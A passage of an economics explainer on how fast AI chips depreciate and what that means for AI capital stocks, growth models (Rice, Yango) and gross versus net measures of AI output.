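At 5% annual losses the ceiling is 20 years' worth of purchases, at 15% it is 6.7 years' worth, and at 30% it is 3.3. If purchases leveled off today after years of growing 2.5-fold annually, the stock could eventually reach 19, 7 or 4 times its current size, respectively. Getting there would take a long time at the lower rates, because the remaining gap halves every 0.69/δ years. After five years the stock would be 5.1 times its current size with 5% losses, 4.2 times with 15% and 3.4 times with 30%. The depreciation rate would therefore make only a moderate difference for several years, even if purchases suddenly stopped growing.

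### If purchases stopped

How fast capacity would fall without any new chips depends on the age of the fleet as well as on how long chips last.

| Years without purchases | Six-year life, after 2.5-fold growth | Six-year life, after flat purchases | 5% lost a year | 15% lost | 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 83% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% | 86% | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 60% | 17% | 78% | 47% | 22% |
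| 6 | 0% | 0% | 74% | 41% | 17% |

A young fleet would keep nearly all its capacity for three years and then lose it abruptly, while a fleet of mixed ages would lose a sixth of its original capacity every year from the start.

In practice, owners wouldn't scrap working chips at six years if they couldn't buy better ones. They would then lose closer to the 1% to 5% of chips that fail each year, leaving 78% to 95% of capacity after five years.

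How many chips stay in use also depends on why investment stopped growing. If a war or an export ban cut off the supply of chips, rents would rise and owners would run even their worst chips. If demand collapsed, rents might fall below running costs and owners would switch off chips that still worked, though they could switch them back on later.

Older investment booms left behind assets that lasted much longer than chips. Steel mills and rail tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years, according to the investment manager Chris Brightman (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, a railroad of constant size has to replace only 2.2% to 2.5% of its tracks each year, while a constant fleet of chips with a six-year life has to replace 17%.

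### Rice's two-asset model

Rice (2026), in *The macroeconomics of AI capacity*, builds a growth model around the high cost of replacing AI hardware. The model divides capital into AI capacity and everything else. AI capacity makes the rest of the economy more productive and produces digital services directly, at little cost per additional unit.

AI capacity's half-life of about seven quarters, mentioned earlier, implies a loss of about 10% a quarter if depreciation alone explains it. Rice's estimate of the effect of a compute tax implies a slightly lower rate. In that estimate, a tax equivalent to two percentage points of depreciation a quarter shrinks the long-run AI stock by about a fifth. If companies' total spending on AI capacity stayed the same, the tax would have raised the cost of owning it by 25%, from 8% of its price each quarter to 10%. Most of the 8% would be depreciation. Both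 estimates are well above 5% to 15% a year, presumably because they include obsolescence.

Rice values a two-percentage-point cut in quarterly depreciation at 0.36% of consumption. Making chips sturdier couldn't achieve that cut, because it amounts to about eight points a year and only 1% to 5% of chips fail annually. Owners would have to use working chips for longer. If they did so only because new chips had stopped improving, people would lose the benefit of better chips, and the 0.36% doesn't account for that loss.

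Replacement spending explains why Rice's model has such large swings in AI investment. Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity, loses 30 a year and buys 40, so its fleet grows by 10. If it buys 10% less, the fleet grows by 6, which is a 40% fall in net investment, but the fleet is less than 4% smaller than it would have been. If the company lost 5 units a year, it would need to buy 15 for the same growth, and buying 10% less would reduce its net investment by 15%.

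### The dilution term

Adding AI capital can lower an economy's growth rate even when the new capital is productive. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, shows this by splitting the effect of one more unit of AI capital on the growth of total capital into four parts:

change in growth = [extra output − extra consumption − (δ_k + g) × extra other capital − (δ_a + g)] / z

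Here z is the total capital stock, g is its growth rate, and δ_a and δ_k are the depreciation rates of AI capital and other capital, which Yango sets at 12% and 8% a year.

The last term, (δ_a + g)/z, is the dilution of AI capital. An extra unit of AI capital needs δ_a of new investment each year to replace what it loses, and another g to grow as fast as the rest of the stock. If it doesn't generate at least that much investment, the same savings have to support a larger stock, and growth slows.

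For example, take an economy with 100 units of capital that grows by 3% a year. One more unit of AI capital needs 0.15 units of investment a year. If it produces 0.40 units a year and people consume half of that, 0.20 is left to invest, and growth rises by 0.05 percentage points. If AI capital depreciated by 30% a year, the extra unit would need 0.33 units of investment, and growth would fall by 0.13 percentage points.

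The example assumes that the extra AI capital doesn't change the amount of other capital. Yango argues that it would attract more buildings and machines, which also need upkeep. This part of the argument is weaker because the earlier result that Yango cites for it holds other capital fixed, and the formula's output term leaves out what the additional buildings and machines would produce.

### Gross and net output

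GDP is a gross measure, so a domestically made chip adds the same amount to GDP whether it expands the buyer's stock or replaces a failed chip. Net domestic product subtracts depreciation.

A technical note from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving makes the same distinction for machines, using a growth formula like Erdil and Besiroglu's. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $50 a year, of which $10 buys new machines. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, the new machines only replace them and the stock never grows. GDP still includes the $10 of investment, but net output is $40.

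*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* explains that buying an imported chip adds nothing to American GDP, because the purchase raises investment and imports by the same amount. The chip's depreciation still lowers American net domestic product in later years.

*When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, from the investment firm Research Affiliates, projects that gross capital spending in the current boom will rise from $175 billion in 2023 to $650 billion in 2026, but that only about $215 billion of the 2026 total will be net investment. Replacement would take the other two-thirds. The estimate assumes that chips earn most of their return in three years. Writing off steadily growing spending over three years gives almost the same split between replacement and net investment.

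That figure measures lost value. If every chip stopped working after three years, replacements would take only about 6% of the capacity that companies buy while purchases grow 2.5-fold a year. The two figures differ so much because a chip starts losing book value long before it stops working, and because companies bought much less capacity three years ago than they do today. Research Affiliates expects chips to stay in service in their fourth year, since they still cover their operating costs. It also bases its case for a three-year life partly on H100 rents below $1 an hour in early 2026, whereas SemiAnalysis put one-year contracts at $2.35 an hour that March.

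Korinek and McKelvey propose an "AI GDP" that treats the AI sector as a separate economy that imports its chips, electricity and labor. New chips count as both investment and imports, so buying them has no net effect on AI GDP. AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, before subtracting depreciation.

Depreciation can be roughly calculated from their estimate that the computing behind AI GDP was worth $219 billion at rental prices, including $12 billion of electricity. Suppose the remaining $207 billion divides in the same proportions as the yearly cost of the $42,000 chip described earlier, which was 15% of its price for investors' returns, 2% for failures and 30% for falling prices. Failed chips would then account for about $9 billion and all lost value for about $140 billion. Net AI GDP would be roughly $240 billion after deducting only enough to maintain the sector's capacity, or $110 billion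 after deducting enough to maintain the owners' wealth.
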